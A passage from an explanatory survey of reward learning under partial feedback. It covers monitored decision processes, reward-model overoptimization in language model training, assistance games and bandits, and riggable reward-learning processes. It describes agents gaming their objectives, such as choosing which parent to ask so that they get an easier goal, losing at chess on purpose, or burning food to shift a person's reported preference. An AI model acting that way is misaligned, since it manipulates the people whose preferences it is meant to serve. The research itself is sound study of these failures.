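Parisi and colleagues' remedy is to separate exploring from estimating. At each step $t$, the learner finds the pair of situation and action that it has tried least often. If it has tried that pair $N$ times and $\ln t / N$ is above a threshold, it goes to that situation and takes the action again. Otherwise it does what looks best. With a threshold of 1, it would try every pair about 7 times in the first thousand steps and 14 times in the first million. To reach the situation it has chosen, the learner uses a second set of estimates, which predict how soon it will reach each target. It can always check these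 because it can see where it is. Parisi and colleagues prove that the learner ends up acting optimally if it can get from any situation to any other and can see every reward under some circumstances.

They tested this in small simulated worlds with five kinds of monitor. One hid half of the non-zero rewards at random, and the others made the learner ask, push a button, find the right expert or complete a sequence of steps to see rewards. The method was the only one of six that learned the best policy in the great majority of runs under every monitor. An optimistic learner did best when the world was predictable and all rewards were visible, but it settled on a worse policy when half of the non-zero rewards were hidden at random.

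To achieve this reliability, the method ignores how bad an action is. One of the test worlds had toxic clouds worth −10 and coins worth at most 1, and the learner would keep returning to the clouds as readily as to anything else it had rarely tried. That is acceptable in a simulation, but with a real principal, a learner might do better to ask a mentor before a trial that could end in disaster.

### Assuming the worst

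Some rewards may never be visible, and then no amount of exploration will reveal the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one path leads to gold bars and another leads to either a snake or a treasure chest worth more than the gold. The learner can never see what the second path brings. An optimistic learner would keep taking that path in the hope of finding out. The paper's learner assumes the worst about any reward it has never seen, so it takes the gold even if the other path leads to the chest.

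If the learner made this assumption from the start, it would not look for rewards that it could have seen. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set aside some episodes in which the learner only tries to see rewards it hasn't seen before. After each failed attempt, it lowers its estimate of the chance of ever seeing that reward. After $n$ failures in a row, the highest chance it still considers plausible is $1 - e^{-b/n}$, where $b$ sets the confidence level. If $b$ is 3, this is 26 per cent after ten failures and 3 per cent after a hundred. In practice, these episodes become rarer over time.

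They prove that the number of steps on which the learner does noticeably worse than the best worst-case policy has an upper limit proportional to $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. Similarly, if the principal complains about the assistant's bad plan in only one round out of twenty, the assistant will have carried it out twenty times on average by the time she first complains, for a total loss of 300.

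The new method beat the algorithm from *Beyond Optimism* in 43 of 48 benchmark tasks and matched it in the other five. In one task, the learner could see rewards only 5 per cent of the time, and never in some cells. It still learned to reach the goal and avoid those cells, while the older algorithm kept visiting them. The hidden cells were worth −10, the lowest possible value, so the learner's pessimistic assumption happened to be true, but it would also have avoided them if their rewards had been high.

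Missing feedback is not by itself a reason for pessimism. In the example of the plan, an assistant that assumes the worst values the plan at 50 and always takes the safe 65. Compared with carrying out the plan, this leaves about thirty of every hundred principals 15 better off in each round and about seventy 25 worse off. A risk-neutral assistant with a calibrated prior should therefore go by the average and carry out the plan. Assuming the worst does better on average only if fewer than 37.5 per cent of such plans are really worth 90, which would mean that the assistant's estimate of 70 per cent was at least 1.8 times the true share.

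A learner's estimates can be badly wrong when it extends what it has seen to things it hasn't. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters plants in a room where it gets feedback only in the left half. A neural network predicted the rewards the robot couldn't see, and the robot looked after both halves about equally well. In principle it had no way of knowing that plants on the right needed water, and it succeeded because they were like the plants on the left. The researchers then put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost the robot a point. The robot kept watering them about as often as the other plants because it never saw the penalty.

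To make the robot more cautious, they trained 500 reward models on the same data from different random starting points. The models tended to give similar rewards for familiar plants and different rewards for unfamiliar ones. The robot then learned a policy by repeatedly drawing ten of the models and improving its average score under the one or five that gave it the lowest scores. It watered familiar plants at least as often as before. It had watered one unfamiliar kind about four times per episode, though this varied widely between runs, and now gave it about a fifth as much water. It had hardly watered the other unfamiliar kinds to begin with. The experiment shows that the robot became more careful, but not that the plants were better off, because it didn't establish whether the unfamiliar plants needed water.

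### Training against a mistaken reward model

Language model training has the same structure as the room with the cacti. People compare only some answers, and the reward model estimates the rest. Nobody rates the answers the language model learns to write unless developers collect new comparisons. A search for the highest score also favours answers the reward model overrates, as in the optimizer's curse.

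Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing against a learned reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a large "gold" reward model to supply the comparisons instead. They trained smaller reward models on these comparisons, then optimized against the smaller models while tracking the gold score. At first both scores rose. Then the gold score fell while the smaller model's score kept rising, which they call *overoptimization*.

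They measured how far the optimized model had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\ln d).$$

The first formula applies to generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score, and the second applies to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two and depend on the reward model. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the scores for up to 60,000.

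The optimizer's curse alone would not make the gold score fall. If the reward model's score were the true value plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then on average half of any apparent gain would be real, and a higher score would still mean a better answer. So the errors must get worse as the search goes on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes overoptimization to the growing difference between the answers the language model now writes and those that people compared. It proposes repeatedly correcting the reward model for the current answers, without new comparisons.

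Developers usually respond with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting model, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

How far it is safe to go depends on how much people have said. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that if the true values of answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain over the starting model is at most

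$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the divergence allowed, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. An answer that nobody compared is only average in expectation, so the learner can gain only by choosing among the $2M$ or fewer answers that people did compare, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With $p$ = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by less than 40 per cent.

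Their experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gold score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, even when random noise reversed a third of the comparisons. For the smallest reward model, $\ln M$ fitted about as well. Either way, developers should let the allowed divergence grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. When a system picks the best of $n$ answers, doubling the comparisons therefore justifies roughly doubling $n$.

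Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a highly capable system pursuing a fixed and slightly wrong objective leads to catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Under the same conditions, limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still gives valuable results.

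### Pessimism in the reward itself

A limit on divergence treats all unusual answers alike, including those the reward model scores correctly. The alternative is to lower the reward only where its estimate is uncertain. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the example of two answers with almost equal estimated rewards, where the slightly higher estimate is much less certain. Ordinary training favors the answer with the higher estimate, whereas pessimistic training favors the more certain one.

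Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula for the adjustment. If $r$ is the uncertain reward, the learner should use

$$\tilde r = -\beta\ln\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right],$$

which for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ equals $\mu - \sigma^2/2\beta$. A large $\beta$ gives the plain average and a very small one gives the worst case. At $\beta$ = 20, the plan that averages 78 counts as 68.6, so the assistant still prefers it to the safe 65. At $\beta$ = 10 it counts as 61.6 and the assistant turns it down. The shortcut for normal distributions can go badly wrong elsewhere. At $\beta$ = 2 it values the plan at −6, although the plan can't be worth less than 50.

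The optimistic version of the formula reverses the signs and gives $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$ for a normal distribution. Uncertainty about an option is a reason to try it if the learner will see the result, but can be a reason to avoid it otherwise. Both versions need an accurate estimate of uncertainty. Developers often use the disagreement among several reward models, but Hahami and colleagues point out that with five models the estimated variance is typically off by about 70 per cent. Models trained on the same data may also share mistakes, which their disagreement would not reveal.

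Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make a reward model pessimistic without measuring uncertainty. After training the model as usual, they repeatedly use it to pick the best of 64 answers and adjust it to score the picked answers lower, relative to ordinary answers, while still making it fit the human comparisons. A high score therefore falls unless the comparisons support it, in which case lowering it would worsen the fit.

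They tested this on summaries of online posts with a language model of 1 billion parameters. A larger model judged each summary against one written by a person. When the system picked the best of 64 summaries, its win rate rose from 32.0 per cent with the ordinary reward model to 39.2 per cent with the pessimistic one. Reinforcement learning gave these win rates:

| | With the divergence penalty | Without it |
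|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, training on the ordinary reward model gave very poor results, which the pessimistic model prevented. But the pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 points above the usual combination of an ordinary reward model and a penalty. Using the pessimistic model and the penalty together gave 36.0 per cent, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of too much pessimism. Their method had a larger advantage in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where it scored 98.3 against 91.8 for the usual combination.

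They also prove that their method does about as well as any policy that picks the best of $n$ answers, provided that the human comparisons cover the answers that policy would give. The proof doesn't apply to answers outside that range. An excellent answer unlike anything people compared can lose its high score for the same reason as a terrible one. Pessimism therefore protects the principal from acts that the learner overrates, but it also preserves the learner's underestimates. People could tell the two answers apart by comparing them, but a pessimistic model will seldom write either. Developers would have to ask for such answers deliberately, much as Kazemipour and colleagues set aside episodes just to observe rewards.

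## Helping a principal who is still learning what they want

An assistant can also learn what a person wants by working alongside her. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a person and a robot that share one reward function, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $s$ is the current situation, $a^H$ and $a^R$ are the person's and the robot's actions, and $\theta$ stands for the utility parameters. Both players know the prior over $\theta$, but only the person knows the value of $\theta$. In each round, both act and see what the other did, and they aim to maximize expected discounted reward. Researchers now call such a model an *assistance game*.

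### A person who knows, and teaches

In one of their examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple is worth $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ somewhere between 0 and 1. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If $\theta$ is 0.49 and she thinks only of her own output, she makes two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that expects her to choose this way learns only that $\theta$ is below one half, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. With the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

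So the person has a reason to teach, even though the game doesn't reward teaching itself. Her full information also makes the game easier to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to cut the computation by an exponential factor.

Most later work keeps the assumption that she knows her own reward function. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. The game had more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next moves, then uses those predictions to search possible futures and choose its own actions. With a simulated builder, it built about 26 per cent of the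 house and reduced the builder's own actions from 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that when someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it learned from the correction and broke others like them. But the participants could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, so none of them had to find out what they wanted to build.

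*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient learning algorithms with a guarantee on the reward earned. In each round the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both then see the reward. Over $T$ rounds they earn at least $1-1/e$, or about 63 per cent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If they agree on a code beforehand, so that she can use a string of actions to tell the assistant which strategy to use, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a share above 63 per cent unless a large family of apparently hard problems has fast randomised solutions.

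Their method treats the assistant's strategy as a menu. Each entry pairs something the person can do with the assistant's response, and she picks the entry that suits her best. A new entry adds less when the menu already has good ones, so an algorithm can find a good menu without checking every possible menu. She can pick the best entry only because she knows her preference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) likewise assumes that the person knows the objective.

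A capable assistant increases the loss from a person's mistakes about her own tastes. Suppose the maker of office supplies believes that $\theta$ is 0.2 when it is 0.8. She makes two staples, worth 0.4 to her, instead of two paperclips, which would have been worth 1.6, so she loses 1.2. The robot relies on her choice and makes 90 staples, worth 18, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 72, so she loses another 54.

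### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues drop the assumption. In their *assistive multi-armed bandit*, each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an option, based on every option and payoff she has seen so far.
2. The robot picks an option, which may be a different one. It knows only her suggestions and its own past choices.
3. The person sees which option the robot picked and receives the payoff.

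Helping someone who knows her tastes is easy in this setting, even if she sometimes slips. Say she asks for each option $i$ with a fixed probability $f_i$, and for the best one most often, with probability $f^*$. A robot that always picks her most frequent request has a total regret of at most

$$\sum_{i:\,\mu_i<\mu^*} \frac{\mu^*-\mu_i}{\left(\sqrt{f^*}-\sqrt{f_i}\right)^2},$$

however long the game lasts. If celeriac is worth 10 and carrots 5, and a diner who knows this asks for celeriac nine times in ten, the limit is 12.5. The proof uses the fact that the chance of a wrong request being in the lead falls exponentially with the number of requests. No learner with noisy payoffs can match this, because such a learner's regret keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

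The same robot can fail badly with a person who is still learning. Chan and colleagues prove this for a greedy person choosing between an option of known value and an uncertain one. Once she suggests the known option and the robot picks it, she keeps suggesting it, as greedy learners do, so it stays her most frequent request. This happens with positive probability even when the uncertain option is better. In the example of carrots and celeriac, it happens at the first dinner.

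Copying the most frequent request can even stop a person from exploring for herself. Suppose a diner usually orders carrots but orders celeriac one night in ten to find out whether she likes it. Her orders look the same as those of an expert who knows she prefers carrots but orders celeriac by mistake one night in ten. The robot treats the diner's celeriac orders as mistakes and serves carrots instead, so she never finds out whether she likes celeriac.

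The robot can avoid this by arranging trials. Chan and colleagues assume only that the person most often suggests whichever option has had the highest average reward so far. Their robot sets aside certain rounds for trying each option and picks her most frequent request in all the others. The trials never stop, but they take up a shrinking share of the rounds. For example, if the robot held a trial in every round whose number is a perfect square, trials would take up 100 of the first 10,000 rounds, or 1 per cent. Because the robot tries every option repeatedly, the person's averages approach the true values and her most frequent request becomes the best option. Regret per round therefore approaches zero.

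In this argument, the robot never observes a payoff. It serves celeriac and learns the result from what the diner orders next. Unlike a principal who gives no sign of disappointment, she keeps making requests that reflect what she has experienced.

### A poor learner who is easy to help

How well a person learns on her own is a poor guide to how well she will do with help. Suppose each option gives a reward of 1 or 0, and she follows a rule called *win-stay-lose-shift*. She asks for the same option again after a 1 and a different one at random after a 0. On her own, she never settles on one option. If there are two options, which give a 1 with probabilities 0.75 and 0.5, she spends a third of her time on the worse one and gets about 83 fewer rewards in a thousand rounds than if she always chose the better one.

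But the robot knows what it last served, and can tell whether the payoff was 1 or 0 by whether she asks for it again. It therefore knows everything she knows, and can follow the best possible bandit strategy. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret any learner could achieve.

They also prove that in any such partnership, if there are $N$ options and the robot picks a wrong one with probability at most $f$, the person's requests must carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits of information about which option is best. With 16 options and an error rate of 5 per cent, this is 2.8 bits. If the person asks for carrots every night whatever happens, their requests carry no information about which option is best.

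### Treating a learner as an expert

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four options, 50 rounds and payoffs of 0 or 1. They trained a neural network to assist each of several kinds of simulated person, and another to assist an expert who knows the best option but sometimes picks at random. The table shows how much each assistant changed the person's total payoff.

| How the person learns | Assistant trained for this kind of learner | Assistant trained for an expert |
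|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a noisy relative of UCB | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four cases out of five, learners did worse with an assistant that treated them as experts than with no assistant. The ε-greedy learner lost most, perhaps because the assistant overruled her experiments. With the right assistant, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. The Gittins learner had little to gain from assistance, and the assistant's imperfect training left her somewhat worse off.

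Wrongly assuming that the person is an expert also makes an assistant's inferences worse. For three of the five kinds of learner, an assistant that made this assumption gave the true payoffs a lower probability density after watching five choices than it had before watching any, so its beliefs would have been more accurate if it had not watched.

An assistant must also make the right assumption about how the person learns. The ε-greedy learner lost payoff with every assistant except the one trained for her. That assistant helped every learner in the table except the Gittins learner, so it may be a reasonable default when nobody knows how a person learns.

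In another version of the game, the robot moves first and either picks an option itself or lets the person pick. It can watch her choose only by giving up its own turn. The trained robot typically began by trying the options evenly so that the person could learn what they were worth. It then watched her choose for a while, and in the remaining rounds it picked the option she seemed to favour. A robot trained to help an expert skipped the first stage, since an expert already knows what the options are worth.

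The simulated people all followed simple rules that the researchers had chosen, and the assistant trained against those same rules. Real diners may change how they learn, or get tired of the assistant's experiments.

### What an onlooker can learn from a learner

Chan and colleagues' robot can arrange trials, but many systems can only observe a person's choices. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask how much of her reward function an observer can recover from those choices while she is still learning.

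They begin with a learner whose regret per round falls to zero. An onlooker can find her best option by predicting each round that it is the one she chose last. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and her total regret over $T$ rounds is at most $f(T)$, the onlooker's is at most $1 + f(T)$. The extra 1 covers the first round, when the onlooker has no earlier choice to copy.

Her other preferences may stay hidden forever. Suppose a diner eats carrots, worth 5 to her, every night. She has no regret whether celeriac is worth 5 to her or nothing, so the onlooker's estimate of celeriac's value must be wrong by at least 2.5 in one of these cases, however many carrot dinners the onlooker sees. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a counterexample of this form to prove that no method can guarantee that the error in its estimated values will shrink for every learner of this type.

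Even the guarantee about the best option doesn't apply to the pessimist who wrongly avoids celeriac, because her regret per dinner never shrinks. An onlooker who copies her will also wrongly avoid celeriac every night.

More is possible with a learner whose choices stay noisy while her estimates converge on the truth. She chooses option $a$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R_t(a)}$, where $\hat R_t(a)$ is her current estimate and a higher $\beta$ means less noise. The onlooker counts her choices and works backwards. If she chooses options $a$ and $b$ in proportions $p_a$ and $p_b$, the estimated difference in their values is

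$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

If $\beta$ = 0.5, celeriac is worth 10 to her and carrots are worth 5, she would eventually choose celeriac about 92.4 per cent of the time, or 12.2 times as often as carrots. Applying the formula to those frequencies recovers the difference of 5. If the total error in her own estimates over $T$ rounds is no more than about $\sqrt{T}$, the onlooker's total error grows at nearly the same rate, so the onlooker's average error per round shrinks towards zero.

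The onlooker learns this much because she keeps choosing the worse option. By eating carrots 7.6 per cent of the time, she loses about 0.38 per dinner indefinitely, so her regret never vanishes. The onlooker must also know $\beta$, since assuming it is 1 when it is 0.5 would halve the estimated difference. The guarantee applies only after she has chosen every option at least once, and it weakens if she chooses some very rarely, so it doesn't help with the options she avoids.

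Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture that, for this noisy learner, the onlooker can predict the choice probabilities that follow from her true values with a total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of at most order $\beta\sqrt{nT}$ for $n$ options. Their formula has no term for rarely chosen options. A second conjecture extends this to tasks in which each choice changes the situation she faces next. A proof of either would also give a guarantee about finding the best option. Both conjectures were open in May 2026.

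An onlooker who knows the learner's exact method can recover more. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues show in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) that such an onlooker can use the timing of her choices to estimate how much worse the other options are. Suppose a learner who follows UCB1 has chosen one option 900 times and another 99 times, and is just switching back to the second. The two options' scores, each an average payoff plus an exploration bonus, must be almost equal at that moment. The onlooker can work out from the counts that the bonuses are about 0.12 and 0.37, so the learner's average payoffs from the two options must differ by about 0.25.

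This works only if the payoffs affect how she explores. A learner who picks at random for a fixed number of rounds and then keeps to the best option reveals only which option won. Guo and colleagues also prove that if she tries an option $n$ times on average, no onlooker can guarantee an average error below $1/(16\sqrt{n})$, so the onlooker's estimate can't keep improving unless she keeps trying the option.

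For an assistant, the learner's current beliefs may be a better target than the true values. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study learners who choose at random in a way that resembles Thompson sampling. Such a learner picks option $a$ with probability

$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $\mu_a$ is her estimate, $\sigma_a$ is her uncertainty, $v$ is a rising function such as the normal distribution's, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Her uncertainty depends on her prior and on how often she has tried each option, so an onlooker who knows the prior can calculate it. If the onlooker can also estimate the probabilities, the formula gives the differences between her estimates.

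Applied to the diner, this would show that she rates celeriac 0.6 below carrots, which the assistant needs to know to judge whether a trial is worthwhile. But her choices provide less information as she settles on one option. With two options and an uncertainty of 1 for each, choosing the worse-looking one 1 per cent of the time implies a difference of 4.7, and 0.1 per cent implies 6.2. An onlooker would need a very long record to tell these two cases apart. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still exploring.

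### Avoidance is weak evidence of dislike

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes that machines should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them. That behaviour includes what a person avoids, but avoidance has several possible explanations.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, someone walks to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, because her route suggests that she set out for the café and gave in to temptation on the way. A program that allowed only for random slips would infer that she prefers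 doughnuts. In another example, someone wants noodles but doesn't know that the noodle shop is closed. People shown such walks also explained them by temptation and false beliefs. A few walks often fit several explanations, so neither people nor the program could always pick one.

Those false beliefs concern the world, but the same reasoning applies to a person's beliefs about her own tastes. An assistant mainly needs to know whether she has tried the option. If a diner keeps ordering carrots after eating celeriac, her orders show that she prefers carrots, but if she has never eaten celeriac, they show only that she expects to like it less.

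Often the assistant won't know which is true. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that she has tried celeriac, and that if she had tried it and loved it she would be ordering it. After a long run of carrots, the probability that she would love celeriac falls from 30 per cent to

$$\frac{0.3\times 0.5}{0.3\times 0.5+0.7} \approx 0.18.$$

A trial would then lose 1.6 and gain 0.9 at each later dinner, so it would be worthwhile if at least two more dinners follow. Asking whether she has ever eaten celeriac would settle the matter with a smaller loss. If she says no, the probability returns to 30 per cent, and if she says yes, it drops to zero.

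### Proposing a trial, and taking no for an answer

The assistant may have no good reason to propose an option even if the principal has never tried it. The shopper with a discount factor of 0.8 had thought about the unfamiliar fruit and was right, by her own standards, to leave it alone. An assistant with the same information would agree with her. An assistant can help if the principal hasn't thought beyond tonight's dinner, or if it knows something she doesn't, such as that people who share her other tastes usually love celeriac. It might also serve a spoonful beside the carrots, so that she loses less if she dislikes it.

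Chan and colleagues' robot replaces the person's choice with its own. Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested a program that only made suggestions. Their 52 participants each made 30 choices per game among six slot machines. The person named a choice, saw the program's suggestion, and was then free to pick any machine. Unlike Chan and colleagues' robot, the program could see the payoffs.

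People switched to the suggested machine only about 4 per cent of the time, roughly once per game, but the suggestions affected what they chose later. The most helpful program was a version of UCB that explored less as the game went on. Alone, its regret was 22, compared with 23 for both ordinary UCB and unassisted people. People who played with it had about 6 points less regret than those who played with ordinary UCB, and did better than unassisted people or the program alone. A suggestion can be useful even if the person turns it down at first, though the same influence could also steer her.

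Researchers have started to train language models to help people who don't yet know what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) describes a simulated user whose goals take shape during a task, and rewards the model for helping the user form those goals. The trained models made users more satisfied and helped them work out their goals better, including in a study with real people. But satisfied users may still have missed something they would have liked more.

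Letting the principal decline has a practical advantage when she knows something the assistant doesn't. Suppose one diner in ten can't bear the smell of celeriac and values a dinner of it at −20, while the other nine each have the usual 30 per cent chance of loving it. If the assistant serves it to everyone without asking, the average loss from the trial is 3.04 per diner. If it offers celeriac and only those who hate the smell refuse, the average loss falls to 0.54.

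Some diners who would have loved celeriac may also refuse it. Say the other nine accept an offer half the time, deciding afresh each night, and 50 more dinners follow tonight's. Repeated offers then gain an average of 65.6 per diner, slightly more than the 64.5 from serving it unasked. After five refusals in a row, the probability that a diner hates the smell rises from 10 to 78 per cent, and serving celeriac anyway would be worthwhile only if at least 60 more dinners followed. Turning down a definite offer is much better evidence of dislike than ordering carrots, so repeated refusals should make the assistant less inclined to try serving it.

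Asking isn't always the better choice by the assistant's own figures. If half of the other nine diners refused for good, the offers would gain only 33.5 per diner, less than the assistant would expect to gain by overruling them. But those figures depend on a prior that may be wrong, and a diner's refusal is one of the few checks on that prior. She may also dislike being overruled, which the assistant should count as a disadvantage of the trial. And people can reasonably want to choose their own dinner even if they sometimes miss something good.

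Letting the principal refuse trials need not prevent full learning. Chan and colleagues' proof requires every option to be tried again and again, but it doesn't require the robot to force the trials. If the assistant keeps offering every option, at longer and longer intervals, and she accepts each offer with at least some fixed probability, she will still try everything as often as the proof requires. The guarantee is lost only for options she would never agree to try.

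## When the learner can influence what it learns

An assistant that decides which foods to offer a diner also decides what evidence either of them will get about her tastes. The learners in the examples so far chose trials for the payoff and for what they might learn. An assistant could also choose a trial because it will probably lead to a conclusion that is easy to act on.

An assistant learning a person's preferences can influence what it learns in three ways. It can influence the evidence, for example by serving celeriac only in a soup with other vegetables. It can influence her answers if the wording of a question changes what she says about a taste that stays the same. It can also influence her preferences, for example if serving celeriac every week makes her come to like it. If her preferences are fixed, only the first two kinds of influence are possible.

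### A child who picks which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its goal while it is already pursuing it. In the paper's example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor. She asks either her mother or her father which to become, and the answer determines her reward function. Banking is the easier career, so she gets a reward of 10 if she ends up with the banker's reward function and 1 if she ends up with the doctor's.

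Suppose she already knows that her mother will say "banker" and her father "doctor". She asks her mother and earns 10. She has learned nothing, because she knew both answers beforehand, and has in effect chosen her own goal. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if its expected conclusion depends on the learner's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions. Write $P(h\mid\pi)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ leads to the history $h$ of actions and observations, and $P(R\mid h)$ for the probability that the process then gives to reward function $R$. The expected conclusion is

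$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h)\,R,$$

an average of the candidate reward functions. In the example it is the banker's function if she asks her mother and the doctor's if she asks her father.

Such a learner may even give up reward under every candidate function to push its conclusion one way. Suppose that asking the mother costs 1, whichever career is right:

| | Value to a banker | Value to a doctor |
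|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

A daughter will become a banker if she asks her mother and a doctor if she asks her father. Asking her father scores 1 point higher under both the banker's and the doctor's utility functions. But she scores each choice by the utility function it leads her to adopt, which gives 9 for asking her mother and 1 for asking her father, so she asks her mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses an action that is worse than another under every utility function it might learn.

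An unriggable process can still go wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white and wants white to win, or plays as black and wants black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals, so that it will want its opponent to win. Each goal still has a 50 per cent chance, so the expected conclusion stays the same. The agent swaps them because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

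Armstrong and colleagues therefore set a stronger requirement. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts outside the learner's control determine the reward function, so that its actions affect only what it finds out about those facts. If $\mu$ stands for a possible state of the world, this means that

$$P(R\mid h)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

The child's process meets this requirement if her parents always agree, since she will then hear the same answer whichever of them she asks.

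A learner that uses Bayes' rule to estimate fixed tastes also meets this condition, because it can't change those tastes. An assistant that burned the celeriac on purpose could not shift its own estimate, because it would know that her disgust was weak evidence of her taste. But suppose its designers had told it to satisfy whatever taste she reported at the end of the month, and carrots were easier to cook well. It could then gain by burning the celeriac so that she would report preferring carrots. So it matters whether designers make the goal her taste or her report of it. Even with the right goal, the assistant needs a correct model of how its own actions affect her reactions.

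### Asking what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy, and the agent pursues whatever goal the process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. For example, the designers could tell the agent to maximize the reward function they would have put in an envelope an hour from now if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still slip its own note into the envelope, but that note is not evidence of what the designers would have written.

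They tested the idea in a simulated room of twelve squares. Money in one square is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope in another is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The default policy is to walk to the mother, so the correct goal is whatever she would say. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career a probability of one half.

| What the agent knows beforehand | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own reckoning | Reward under the correct goal | Counterfactual agent's reward |
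|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the ordinary agent walks across the room to get an answer it already knows. In the second, it avoids both parents, because until it asks, it can value the money half as much as a banker would. In the third, it asks the father, which saves two steps, though he contradicts the mother half the time.

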